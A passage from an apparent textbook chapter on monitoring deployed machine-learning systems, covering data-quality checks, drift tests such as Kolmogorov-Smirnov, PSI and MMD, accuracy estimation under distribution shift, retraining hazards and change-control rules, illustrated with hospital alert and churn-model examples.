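An audit large enough to measure sensitivity can take months, and a bank may wait even longer to learn which borrowers default. The inputs, however, are available as soon as the system uses them. A team can check them for faults, test whether they still resemble the baseline, and try to estimate the system's current accuracy from them. These checks give earlier warning than an audit but can't replace one, because a model can become much less accurate without any change in its inputs.

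### Checks on live data

For each input at each site, a program can record daily the share of missing values, the share outside the possible range, the median, and any category that did not occur at baseline. The range and the median detect different errors. If a hospital switches from Fahrenheit to Celsius, a normal temperature of 98.6 arrives as 37, and a range check detects the error because no living patient has a temperature of 37°F. If the hospital switches from pounds to kilograms, a weight of 150 arrives as 68, which is also a plausible weight in pounds, so the error shows up only as a drop in the median.

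The limits are set from ordinary variation at baseline. The hypothetical hospital screens about 2,300 patients a week. If 4% of them usually have no glucose result, the weekly share has a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points, so three-standard-deviation limits are roughly 2.8% and 5.2%.

The program has to count missing values before the system fills them in. Many systems replace a gap with an average or a zero, so the model receives a complete record. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will cancel. The system looks up each user's listening history in another table. If the identifiers stop matching, the lookup fails, the system enters zero, and keen listeners look as if they had lost interest. The team can't distinguish this from a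 real fall in listening using the inputs alone, so it needs to log whether each lookup succeeded, when each value was last refreshed, and which version of the software computed it. The refresh time matters because week-old values can pass every range check.

A large fault may do little harm. Leest and colleagues added five faults to real data from such a service and followed the effects over 12 weeks. In week 6, user-profile lookups were failing for a substantial share of users, but repairing them would have helped little. A wrong translation of payment methods was doing more damage. In week 12, refreshing the out-of-date listening data would even have lowered the model's F1, a score that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value.

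### Comparing one input at a time

Inputs can also change without any fault. To notice this, a team compares a recent sample with the baseline. Suppose it divides the alert's risk scores into five bands and finds these shares:

| Score band | Baseline | Later month | Baseline, running total | Later month, running total | Contribution to stability index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5% | 0.035 |
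| Second | 20% | 15% | 30% | 20% | 0.014 |
| Third | 40% | 35% | 70% | 55% | 0.007 |
| Fourth | 20% | 25% | 90% | 80% | 0.011 |
| Highest | 10% | 20% | 100% | 100% | 0.069 |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the running totals. If $F_{old}(z)$ and $F_{new}(z)$ are the shares of each sample at or below the value $z$, its statistic is the largest gap between them:

$$D=\max_z\,|F_{old}(z)-F_{new}(z)|$$

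The largest gap at the band edges is 15 percentage points, at the top of the third band. The test normally uses individual scores, which could show a slightly larger gap. Whether 15 points is statistically significant depends on the number of patients. For two samples of $n$ patients each, the 5% limit is about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$, or 19 points for 100 patients and 1.9 points for 10,000. A small clinic would therefore miss this change, while a large hospital would get an alarm for a change one-seventh the size.

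The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is a reasonable default for a numerical input when samples are of moderate size. It is weak at detecting changes at the extremes of the range, because the running totals there are close to 0 or 100% in both samples. Dolin and colleagues recommend the related Anderson-Darling test when rare, extreme values matter. A chi-squared test compares the counts for categorical inputs, such as the ward a patient came from.

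The population stability index measures the size of a change instead of its statistical significance. With $p_i$ as the baseline share in band $i$ and $q_i$ as the later share,

$$\text{PSI}=\sum_i (q_i-p_i)\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

The highest band contributes $(0.20-0.10)\times\ln 2=0.069$, and the five bands add up to about 0.136. By custom, a value below 0.1 counts as stable, 0.1 to 0.25 as a moderate change, and anything higher as a major one. These limits come from credit scoring, where lenders use the index to check whether new applicants resemble the ones used to build a scorecard. They don't correspond to any fixed rate of false alarms or loss of accuracy. If nothing has changed, two samples of 100 divided into five bands still give an index above 0.1 about 29% of the time. For two samples of 10,000, even a value above 0.002 would be unusual.

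The index suits a dashboard because it works for both numbers and categories and doesn't become more sensitive as the hospital collects more data. However, it misses movement within a band, and an empty band makes it infinite, so analysts merge empty bands with others. It also doesn't account for which bands matter most. An index of 0.136 counts as moderate, but if only the highest band triggers alerts, the nurses have twice as many to answer.

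### Comparing all inputs together

Both methods can miss a change in how inputs combine. Suppose a fast heart rate and low blood pressure used to occur in different patients and now occur in the same patients. Each input has the same distribution as before, so no test of a single input will detect the change.

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares whole records. It uses a function $k$, called a kernel, that gives a similarity near 1 for two records that are almost alike and near 0 for two that are very different. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, used a common choice, $k(x,x')=e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/\sigma}$, with $\sigma$ set to the median distance between records. If $x$ and $x'$ are two different old records and $z$ and $z'$ two different new ones, then

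$$\text{MMD}^2=\text{average of }k(x,x')+\text{average of }k(z,z')-2\times\text{average of }k(x,z)$$

If similarity averages 0.60 within each sample and 0.50 between them, the result is $0.60+0.60-2\times 0.50=0.20$. The result will be close to zero if the two samples come from the same distribution. To judge whether 0.20 is large, the analyst mixes the records from both samples, splits them at random into two groups, and recalculates. Repeating this 999 times shows how often chance produces a value that high.

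MMD is a good choice when combinations of inputs matter and there aren't too many inputs, because its statistical power declines as their number grows. The number of comparisons rises with the square of the sample size, so Rabanser and colleagues used it on no more than 1,000 new examples at a time. MMD also doesn't identify which inputs changed.

Another option is to train a classifier to tell old records from new ones. The analyst labels baseline records 0 and recent records 1, trains on half of them, and tests on the rest. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess. With 1,000 test records, half old and half new, accuracy above about 53% would be significant at the 5% level. Engineers can often see what changed by looking at the records the classifier most confidently labels as new. This method needs more data than the others, because only half the records are left for the test,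 and a poor classifier will miss real changes. The analyst must also remove dates and record numbers, which would separate old records from new ones perfectly even if nothing else had changed.

### Many tests and false alarms

Testing many inputs multiplies false alarms just as testing every week does. If the alert has 34 independent inputs and none of them has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is

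$$1-0.95^{34}\approx 0.83$$

The remedy is again to divide the 5% among the tests, which is known as a Bonferroni correction. Each input then raises an alarm only if its p-value is below $0.05/34$, or about 0.0015. The overall 5% limit holds whether or not the inputs are independent, which is why Rabanser and colleagues chose this correction. This matters because some inputs, such as body temperature and heart rate, tend to rise together.

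The correction makes each test less sensitive, though perhaps by less than expected. With 2,300 patients in each sample, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needs a gap of about 4 percentage points to signal a change without the correction and 5.6 with it. If the hospital also wants to limit false alarms to 5% over a year of weekly tests, it has to further divide the significance threshold by 52, which raises the required gap to about 7 points.

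### What the tests detected in experiments

Rabanser and colleagues ran an influential early comparison of these methods on two collections of small images, MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's photographs. They altered only the test images, for example by adding noise, removing examples of one class, or making tiny changes designed to fool a classifier. They applied each alteration to 10%, 50% or 100% of the test images and gave the detectors between 10 and 10,000 images. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, too many for most tests, so they compared several ways of condensing the images. Overall, the best approach was to run the tests on the outputs of a classifier already trained on the original images. The alterations were artificial, but the method was practical for later teams because a hospital that runs a model already has its outputs.

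Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested drift detection on a real change, the arrival of COVID-19. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after it arrived, from a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario, and a model that looked for 14 findings. Their main detector applied MMD to a condensed version of each image together with the model's outputs. It raised an alarm during the first wave, though with a delay, and the model's average AUROC hardly changed.

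Kore and colleagues correctly conclude that performance figures are a poor way to detect drift. But a hospital manager could conclude from the same result that the detector raised an alarm about a change that did no measurable harm to the model. The averages could have hidden some harm. In other experiments by the same team, scores for individual findings changed more than the average over all 14.

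The team also changed the mix of patients artificially and compared 4,000 images from before the change with 4,000 from after. The detector picked up a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but picked up an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. The researchers couldn't explain the difference. Sample size also mattered a great deal. With 4,000 images in each set, the detector picked up an increase in the proportion of men only when it reached 40%, and with 500 the result never reached significance. A small clinic may take months to produce 4,000 X-rays, and the model could have misread many of them by then.

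### Estimating accuracy by reweighting old cases

A shift test can't measure how much accuracy has changed. Importance weighting tries to do so by giving labelled baseline cases the mix of current ones. Suppose the alert was right for 94% of planned admissions and 79% of emergency admissions, and that 70% of baseline patients were planned. Overall accuracy was

$$0.70\times 0.94+0.30\times 0.79=89.5\%$$

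If only 40% of this month's patients are planned admissions, each planned case in the baseline gets a weight of $0.40/0.70\approx 0.57$ and each emergency case a weight of $0.60/0.30=2$. The estimated accuracy is then $0.40\times 0.94+0.60\times 0.79=85\%$, calculated without following up any new patients.

With many inputs, the general formula for a model $f$ and $n$ baseline cases is

$$\widehat{\text{accuracy}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)\,\mathbf 1[f(x_i)=y_i],\qquad w(x)=\frac{P_{new}(x)}{P_{old}(x)}$$

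where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The classifier that separates old records from new can supply the weights. If it was trained on equal numbers of each and gives a record an 80% probability of being new, the weight is $0.8/0.2=4$.

Importance weighting fails when the baseline has no patients similar to the current ones. For example, if the baseline contains only adults and a children's ward opens after release, no weighting of the baseline can represent the children. If the baseline has only a few similar patients, they get very large weights and the estimate depends mostly on them. The method also assumes pure covariate shift, meaning that patients with the same inputs have the same chance of the condition as before.

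Data faults break this assumption too. In the streaming example, a listener whose history was replaced by zero is much less likely to cancel than someone who really stopped listening, but importance weighting treats the two as alike. Leest and colleagues measured the effect on a model that predicted cancellations, comparing importance weighting with optimal transport. Optimal transport matches each new record to an old one and assumes that the old outcome still applies. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1, on a scale from 0 to 1.

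| What changed | Assume no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users really listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half of the lookups failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well for one cause and did worse than no adjustment for the other. Leest and colleagues therefore propose reproducing the fault in the labelled baseline before weighting. If 60% of ages are now missing, the analyst deletes 60% of ages from the baseline, fills the gaps as the live system does, and then weights the cases using only the unaffected inputs. When values were missing from the cancellation data, the average error in estimated accuracy was 3.0 percentage points with this method, 4.9 with ordinary importance weighting and 13.5 with no adjustment.

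The improvement depends on knowing which faults occurred. The researchers simulated the faults and, in most experiments, assumed that the team had identified them correctly. Even so, the estimate missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8 of the 12-week illustration, when the share of users who cancelled nearly doubled. Outcomes in that example took 37 days to arrive, so a real company would have relied on the wrong estimate for more than a month.

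### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

A calibrated model's own probabilities imply how often it should be right. Suppose it gives four patients probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, and the cut-off is 0.5. It predicts the condition for the first two, with a 90% and an 80% chance of being right. It predicts no condition for the others, with a 70% and a 90% chance of being right. Expected accuracy is

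$$\frac{0.9+0.8+0.7+0.9}{4}=82.5\%$$

The same numbers give other measures. The two flagged patients should include $0.9+0.8=1.7$ true cases, an expected positive predictive value of 85%.

Neural networks are usually overconfident, so their average confidence tends to overstate their accuracy. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (Roschewitz and Glocker, 2023) describes two common corrections. Suppose that at baseline the average confidence was 93% but accuracy was 89.5%. "Difference of confidences" subtracts the 3.5-point gap from every later average. "Average thresholded confidence" finds the cut-off that 89.5% of baseline predictions exceed, then uses the share of later predictions above that cut-off as the accuracy estimate.

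Both corrections assume that confidence means the same thing for new cases as for old ones. This assumption often fails, because a network can be very confident about an image unlike anything in its training data. Roschewitz and Glocker therefore add a check that uses the network's internal representation to measure each new image's average distance from its 25 nearest neighbours in the training set. If that distance exceeds the average distance for 99% of validation images, they count the prediction as wrong regardless of its confidence. In 13 image-classification tasks, adding the check with separate limits for each class typically reduced the error of the thresholded method by about 30%.

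An overall correction can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a model predicts "no condition" for 900 of 1,000 patients with an average confidence of 97%, and is right for 95% of them. It predicts "condition" for the other 100 with an average confidence of 60%, and is right for 78%. Average confidence and accuracy are both 93.3% overall, so calibration seems perfect. But if the model later predicts "condition" for 300 of 1,000 patients, with the same confidence and accuracy for each answer as before, average confidence falls to 85.9% while accuracy falls only to 89.9%.

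*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a free software tool that corrects each predicted class separately and averages several measures of confidence. In three image-classification tasks, its estimate of accuracy was wrong by 3.1 percentage points on average, compared with 4.9 for the best earlier method. Its average errors were much larger for sensitivity (15.8 points) and positive predictive value (24.1 points). These averages include tasks with many rare classes, so they may not apply to a yes-or-no alert. But an estimate with a typical error of 24 points could easily miss the 16-point drop in positive predictive value, from 30% to 14%, in the first section's example.

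Li and colleagues designed MOVAL mainly for changes in scanners and imaging settings. They warn that it relies on label definitions staying the same and the population staying similar, and they offer no guarantee for other changes. When the change may be severe, they recommend checking the estimate against a small labelled sample.

### Why the estimate need not move under concept drift

Return to the four patients and suppose that a new virus now causes the symptoms of the first two. Their measurements are the same as before, so the model still gives 0.9 and 0.8, but their true chances of having the condition are now 0.5 and 0.4. The estimate stays at 82.5%. True expected accuracy is

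$$\frac{0.5+0.4+0.7+0.9}{4}=62.5\%$$

The estimate is an average of numbers calculated from the inputs, so it can't change while the input distribution stays the same, even if the outcomes change. Better calibration at baseline wouldn't help, because the model was perfectly calibrated until the virus arrived. Importance weighting has the same weakness. When the input distribution is unchanged, every weight is 1, so the estimate equals the baseline accuracy.

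No method can avoid this problem without further assumptions. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, point out that even when old and new inputs have the same distribution, the new outcomes could be anything. They propose an assumption broader than pure covariate or prevalence shift, under which the outcome and a few inputs may change together but the other inputs must relate to them as before. For example, cancellations might rise in some states and fall in others, while customers who cancel in a given state still behave as they used to. On real datasets with natural shifts, their method reduced estimation error by up to 66%. But a team that needs such an estimate has no new outcomes, so it can't check whether the assumption holds for its own data.

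### The case for formal tests

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should routinely use statistical tests to monitor AI tools. They cite a review that found only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. They say existing checks tend to be manual and sporadic, and patients may be harmed before clinicians notice a decline in performance. They call a method statistically valid if it sets explicit limits on false alarms and missed changes, under stated assumptions, and others can reproduce it.

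Their procedure first tests whether the data have changed. If they have, the hospital obtains reference labels and tests whether performance has dropped by more than the tolerance $\tau$ it chose in advance. If so, it looks for the patients most affected and collects more labels from them to correct the model.

The two-stage procedure leaves the model unchanged until someone has evidence of a problem, and it saves expensive labels for when they seem most useful. A model that keeps updating itself, by contrast, needs a steady supply of labels, and an auditor can't easily establish which version was used for which patient. Bayesian change-point detection, which calculates the probability that a change has occurred, requires prior estimates that hospitals rarely have.

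The data test, which decides when to collect labels, is the weak point. Unlike the performance test, it has no tolerance for small changes, because its null hypothesis is that the old and new distributions are exactly equal. In a working hospital, they never quite are. With a year's 120,000 patients in each sample, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap of 0.6 percentage points is statistically significant. The guarantee of a 5% false-alarm rate is therefore of limited value, because it applies only when nothing has changed.

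### Harmless alarms and silent failures

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested this problem by making changes they knew were harmless. The last layer of a neural network multiplies a set of internal numbers by fixed weights. If an output were twice the first number plus the second, adding 1 to the first and subtracting 2 from the second would leave it the same. The researchers made three changes of this kind to the 1,024 internal numbers of each of two public chest X-ray models. The outputs stayed the same to about 13 decimal places. An MMD test on a summary of the internal numbers raised an alarm for all six changes, while the same kind of test on the outputs raised no alarms.

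They then distorted the X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring, rotating or darkening them. The test on internal numbers detected the distortion in 97% of cases, and the test on outputs in 52%. On unaltered images, each test gave a false alarm only once or twice in 30 tries, so neither was oversensitive.

The size of the change also did not reliably predict how much performance worsened. Badea and colleagues mainly measured performance by the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes. Forecasts of the increase in this score based on the average change in predicted probabilities had less than half the error of always guessing the average increase. Forecasts based on signals from the internal numbers were no better than that guess. When the researchers used AUROC instead, the MMD signal from the internal numbers gave the best forecasts, and the average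 change in probabilities did worse than guessing the average.

The two models' AUROCs, 0.73 and 0.71, were below the 0.75 minimum that the researchers had set in advance, which weakens the result somewhat. Two further networks that met the standard for that part of the study, with AUROCs of about 0.77, gave the same result for harmless changes. On these networks, the test on internal numbers also failed in the opposite way, missing all six shifts that the researchers made directly to the outputs. The test on outputs caught the four larger shifts, each of which had worsened the Brier score.

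The data test raises many alarms about harmless changes and can miss concept drift, in which the same inputs come to predict different outcomes, even when the drift does great harm. Dolin and colleagues include a test for concept drift, but it requires reference labels, and they list the shortage of labels as an unsolved problem. A hospital that collects labels only after its inputs change will not detect concept drift that occurs without such a change.

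The objection doesn't affect their performance test, which compares a measured drop with a tolerance the hospital has chosen. A hospital can still run that test on a schedule, whatever the inputs show. If an alarm goes off about the outputs, the hospital has good reason to bring the next audit forward. An alarm about the inputs alone is a reason to look for a broken feed or a new machine, and it may help explain a decline that the audit has found.

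A hospital that can review 400 patients a month might choose 300 of them at random and reserve the other 100 for patients who look least like the baseline. For this kind of targeted check, Rabanser and colleagues suggest having experts label the cases that the classifier most confidently marks as new, then seeing how often the model gets them right. If the model does badly, the shift is probably harmful. But the result applies only to unusual patients, so the hospital has to weight those 100 cases before combining them with the random 300.

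## Responding to an alarm and releasing a corrected system

An alarm means only that a measurement has crossed a limit. The team still has to confirm that the change is real, limit any harm in the meantime, and find the cause before it chooses a remedy. The cause matters because retraining on the latest data makes some faults worse. The team then tests the remedy, releases it gradually, and checks that it works in service.

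### Confirming the signal and limiting harm

Suppose the weekly positive predictive value of the invented hospital alert falls to 20%, below its limit of 22.2%. Late results may explain the fall. In a normal week, 93 of the 310 alerts are true. If staff haven't yet recorded the diagnosis for a third of those, analysts will count only 62 and get 20%, even though the alert's performance hasn't changed. The team should also check whether anyone has altered the threshold, the definition of a case or the muting rule, and ask a clinician to review a random sample of the week's alerts.

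If the possible harm is serious, the team should limit it before finishing these checks. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, did this twice in 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator. On 20 April, its safety committee began reviewing six events in which cars had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, five of them on the previous day. The committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. This time the committee restricted freeway driving until engineers had found and dealt with the root causes, and service began to resume on 25 June. The April measures evidently hadn't covered every way into a construction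 zone, so a team should think carefully about what must be fixed before it lifts a restriction.

Switching a system off can also do harm, and how much depends on the fallback, which is what people do without the system. If nurses' own checks would catch 300 of the hospital's 500 monthly cases, an alert whose sensitivity has dropped from 80% to 70% still finds 350, or 50 more. Switching it off makes sense only if its false alerts do more harm than missing those 50 cases would. When Michigan's hospital turned off its sepsis alerts in 2020, it had to rely on staff to recognise sepsis.

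The fallback therefore has to work without the system. A paper checklist that uses the same faulty laboratory feed won't help, and neither will a manual check that nobody has practised for two years. The hospital should rehearse the fallback and measure how many cases it catches.

### Finding the cause and choosing a remedy

Replaying old data is the quickest way to narrow the search. The team takes a month of saved raw inputs from the baseline period, runs them through today's software and compares the scores with the ones it stored at the time. If the scores differ, someone has changed the software, the model or a setting. If they match, the team looks for a change in the incoming data or in the world, starting with the date and the sites where the decline began.

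*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* notes that correcting a technical error, such as one that appears after a data standard is revised, is sometimes enough to restore performance. Performance problems with other causes need different remedies.

| Cause | Suitable remedy | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory sends a new unit | Convert the unit and rescore the affected patients | Retraining on mixed units, so that the model fails again once someone repairs the feed |
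| The condition becomes rarer, but AUROC holds steady | Recalibrate, then reconsider the threshold | Retraining, which needs many more labels |
| Staff can't answer all the alerts, but accuracy is unchanged | Raise the threshold and accept more missed cases | Leaving staff to choose which alerts to ignore |
| New patients are unlike any in the training data | Restrict use until the team has labelled enough of them | Trusting the overall accuracy figure |
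| The same inputs now call for a different answer | Retrain on new labels, or withdraw the system if there are too few | Moving the threshold, which only trades one error for another |
| The fault arrived with a new release | Return to the previous release | Retraining before anyone has found the fault |

Recalibration corrects the predicted probabilities without changing the rest of the model. If $p$ is the old probability and $p'$ the corrected one, a common method is

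$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}=a+b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The team estimates $a$ and $b$ from recent labelled cases. A negative $a$ lowers every prediction, and a $b$ between 0 and 1 makes extreme predictions more moderate. In the first section's example, where prevalence falls from 5% to 2% and nothing else changes, $b$ is 1 and $a$ is about −0.95, which turns a prediction of 50% into 28%. Estimating two numbers takes far fewer labels than retraining the model. But recalibration with a positive $b$ keeps patients in the same order, so it can't reverse a fall in AUROC. The heart-surgery model EuroSCORE was a good candidate for recalibration because it overestimated deaths while its AUROC held steady.

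Recalibration can also unintentionally change the effective alert threshold. If the hospital keeps sending alerts at a predicted risk of 10%, that corrected 10% corresponds to about 22% on the old scale. The hospital then sends fewer alerts and misses a larger share of the remaining cases. It may still prefer this, but someone should decide whether to keep the 10% threshold.

Rollback, which means returning to the previous release, works only if the team has kept the old model together with its data-preparation software, threshold and calibration. It doesn't help when the problem comes from a change outside the system. For example, if the laboratory has switched units, the old version will receive the same wrong numbers as the new one.

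### How retraining can do harm

A model retrained on recent data also learns the errors in those data. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, simulated this with public intensive-care records, retraining a sepsis model ten times as new batches arrived. In the last round, they added 25,000 records with corrupted inputs and labels to 23,994 earlier ones. On a fixed test set of 4,067 patients, sensitivity fell from 82% in the previous round to 43%, while AUROC fell only from 0.919 to 0.912. The model still ranked patients well, so the corruption presumably affected mainly its probabilities and its threshold, which the program derived from the training data. A team that checked only AUROC would have released a model that missed more than half of sepsis cases.

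The system's alerts can also distort the labels. Suppose that 40% of patients with a certain pattern of results would deteriorate without treatment, and that treatment after an alert halves this to 20%. A model retrained on the records of these treated patients estimates the risk for such patients at 20%, and if the alert threshold is 30%, it no longer flags them. They then go untreated, 40% deteriorate, and the model flags them again after the next retraining. To avoid this, the hospital has to record which patients staff treated because of an alert and adjust for that treatment before retraining.

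A retrained model may get better on new cases and worse on old ones. Afdideh and colleagues also retrained a program that outlines brain tumours, using scans from before surgery and after treatment. As the training set grew from 1,350 patients to 2,150, the program's average overlap with the reference outlines rose from 0.89 to 0.93 on the newest batch but fell from 0.74 to 0.71 on the fixed test set. Part of the rise may be due to the newer batches being easier. The later versions failed the researchers' acceptance rules. Rejecting them is right if the hospital still sees patients like those in the fixed test set, but otherwise it holds back a better program. Training only on recent data is especially likely to make a model worse on rare cases, because the data may include too few of them. For example, two months of summer data contain few influenza cases, and a group with 20 true cases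 a month contributes only 40.

A more accurate model can still lead to worse decisions if its errors are unfamiliar to staff. Suppose the old version is wrong for 100 of 1,000 patients, mostly people on dialysis, and staff have learned to catch 80 of these errors. The new version is wrong for 70 patients, but the old version was right for 50 of them. If staff catch 16 of the 20 familiar errors and none of the new ones, the number of uncaught errors rises from 20 to 54. The team should therefore list the new errors before release and show users examples.

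### Scheduled and triggered retraining

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, retraining after a test detected a shift in the data gave better results than retraining at fixed intervals. The test used 1,000 hospital encounters and a p-value threshold of 0.01. The schedule also mattered, and the best results came from updating every 120 days on the previous 60 days of data. Training on longer periods led to overfitting and to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses what it learned earlier as it learns from new data.

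The study also reports that triggered updating raised AUROC by 0.44 during the COVID-19 pandemic compared with leaving the model unchanged. A gain this large is hard to believe, because the unchanged model would then have scored at most 0.56, barely better than chance, but it is more credible that updating improved AUROC to some extent.

The sepsis simulation gives another reason not to retrain on a fixed schedule alone. In its first five rounds, all the new patients came from the same hospital and the inputs didn't shift. The training set doubled from 8,134 patients to 16,268, but AUROC rose only from 0.922 to 0.924, and each of the five new releases could have introduced an error.

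A retraining trigger that depends only on inputs will miss concept drift and react too late to changes the team could have foreseen. *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms in Health Care* gives the example of a new CT scanner that produces slices 1 mm thick instead of 5 mm, where developers can retrain the model before the hospital starts using the scanner. It seems best to schedule audits and to retrain when an audit finds a decline in performance or the team knows a change is coming.

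### Running the new version silently

Before release, the hospital should run the new version on live patients without showing its scores to staff, while the old version continues to send alerts. The two will agree on most patients, so reviewers need to examine only the disagreements.

Suppose that in one month the new version flags 120 patients that the old version does not, and 25 of them have the condition. The old version flags 80 that the new one does not, and 10 of them have it. The new version would have found 15 more of the month's 500 cases, a gain of 3 percentage points in sensitivity, and raised 25 more false alerts. If the two versions were equally sensitive, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 10 would occur less than 2% of the time. Reviewers can make this comparison by checking the 200 records that only one version flagged, whereas measuring one version's sensitivity to within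 5 percentage points takes an audit of 4,920 records.

The comparison is biased towards the new version because staff act only on the old version's alerts. If treatment prevents the condition in half of the patients the old version correctly flags, its 10 recorded cases would have been 20 without treatment. Correcting for this reduces the new version's lead from 15 cases to 5.

A silent trial also can't show how staff will respond to the new alerts, so the hospital should start with one ward and keep the old version ready. At 31 alerts a week, a collapse in performance will be noticeable within days, but a small decline may take months to detect. The audits therefore have to continue after the last ward has switched.

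### A change-control plan as a set of rules

A change-control plan sets the standard for a new version in advance, because people who have spent months working on it are not the best judges of whether it is good enough. The US Food and Drug Administration, which accepts such plans for medical devices, expects them to describe the permitted changes, the procedure for making and testing each one, and its likely impact.

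The plan might let the supplier recalibrate the invented alert on the latest six months of audited patients and move its threshold within a stated range, but not add inputs. It might require a sensitivity of at least 78% on both a fixed test set and a recent sample, and no more than 1,100 false alerts a month. It might also require four weeks of silent running and a rehearsed rollback. Any other change would need a new review.

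AEGIS, which Afdideh and colleagues developed at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, turns a plan of this kind into rules that a program can apply. After each retraining, the program works through four possible decisions and stops at the first that applies. These are the settings for the sepsis model:

- **Reject:** sensitivity on the fixed test set is below 65%, or another safety measure is below its minimum.
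- **Clinical review:** sensitivity is below 66%, specificity is below 60%, or sensitivity is more than 1.5 points below the first approved model's 72.3%.
- **Conditional approval:** between 30% and 70% of the 34 monitored inputs have shifted. The hospital may release the new version but must monitor it more closely.
- **Approve:** none of the above applies.

A separate alarm for the model already in use goes off if the last fully approved version performs badly on the newest batch, or if more than 90% of the monitored inputs have shifted. A rejection together with an alarm is the worst result, because the current model is failing and there is nothing to replace it with. The hospital then needs its fallback.

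| Round | New data | Sensitivity | Specificity | Inputs shifted | Decision | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Initial training set, Hospital A | 72.3% | 93.3% | 0% | Approve | No |
| 5 | More patients from Hospital A | 75.3% | 92.9% | 0% | Approve | No |
| 6 | Patients from Hospital B | 80.9% | 88.1% | 41% | Conditional approval | No |
| 7 | Clean batch, but cross-site data in the training set | 70.2% | 95.0% | 0% | Clinical review | No |
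| 8 | 100 patients with extreme values | 69.7% | 95.6% | 100% | Approve | Yes |
| 9 | Clean batch | 82.4% | 85.6% | 3% | Approve | No |
| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 42.8% | 99.9% | 100% | Reject | Yes |

The run produced all four decisions, but the researchers had designed rounds 6 to 10 to do so. The run shows that the program follows its rules but provides little evidence that the rules would protect patients. The researchers call the thresholds illustrative and say a real product would need a formal risk analysis to set them. The model used measurements from each patient's whole stay, including the length of the stay, so it couldn't have predicted sepsis in advance. The drift score can't detect concept drift. The check on the current model's performance might detect the resulting errors, but only once the new patients have labels.

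In round 9, the new version would have set off alerts for 14.4% of patients without sepsis, more than double the first model's 6.7%. The program still approved it because the rules compared it with the first model only on sensitivity.

### Why round 8 deserved a review

In round 8, the program approved a new version whose sensitivity was 2.6 points below the first model's, although the tolerance was 1.5. A slightly better version had gone to clinical review one round earlier. Afdideh and colleagues report that a simpler set of rules without the alarm would have sent the round 8 version to review too. They attribute the approval to "gold-standard deferral", which apparently means that the program sets aside the comparison with the first model when the alarm goes off.

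The researchers argue that releasing an acceptable replacement is more urgent when the deployed model is failing. That is reasonable if the replacement does better on the patients the current model fails on. But the approval relied on the fixed test set, which contains no such patients. The 100 distorted records made up only 0.5% of the new version's training data, so there was little reason to expect it to handle such records better. The drift rule is also odd, because a shift in 41% of inputs led to conditional approval and a shift in all of them led to full approval.

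At the invented hospital, replacing the round 5 model with the round 8 model would miss about 28 more cases a month but raise about 260 fewer false alerts. A safer rule would require the new version to beat the old one on a labelled sample of the new patients and stay within tolerance on the fixed set. At 5% prevalence, a sample of 100 patients would include only about five true cases, so the hospital would have to use its fallback for the affected patients while it collected more labels. If a broken feed caused distorted measurements like these, the right remedy would be to repair the feed and leave the model unchanged.

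### Detecting a change of hospital

Afdideh and colleagues also tested the drift score on a real difference between two hospitals. The drift score is the share of monitored inputs that differ significantly from the reference sample. They set the limits using only data from Hospital A. For each batch size, they then drew 100 batches of other patients from Hospital A and 100 batches of patients from Hospital B. AUROC here is the probability that a random batch from Hospital B has a higher drift score than a random batch from Hospital A.

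| Patients per batch | AUROC of the drift score | Average score, Hospital B | Hospital B batches above the 0.30 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0% |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0% |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 11% |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 100% |

In batches of 100 patients, the score separated the hospitals perfectly, but no batch crossed the limit of 0.30. The same difference is statistically significant for more inputs in a larger batch, so a small clinic is much less likely than a large hospital to reach a fixed limit. The hypothetical hospital screens 500 patients in a day and a half, while a unit that sees 50 a week would need ten weeks to screen that many. Small units should use a lower limit or combine several batches.

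None of Hospital A's 100 batches crossed the limit, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. No batch from Hospital B reached 0.90 either, so the drift score would not have set off the alarm even after a move to a different hospital.

### Waymo's school-bus fix

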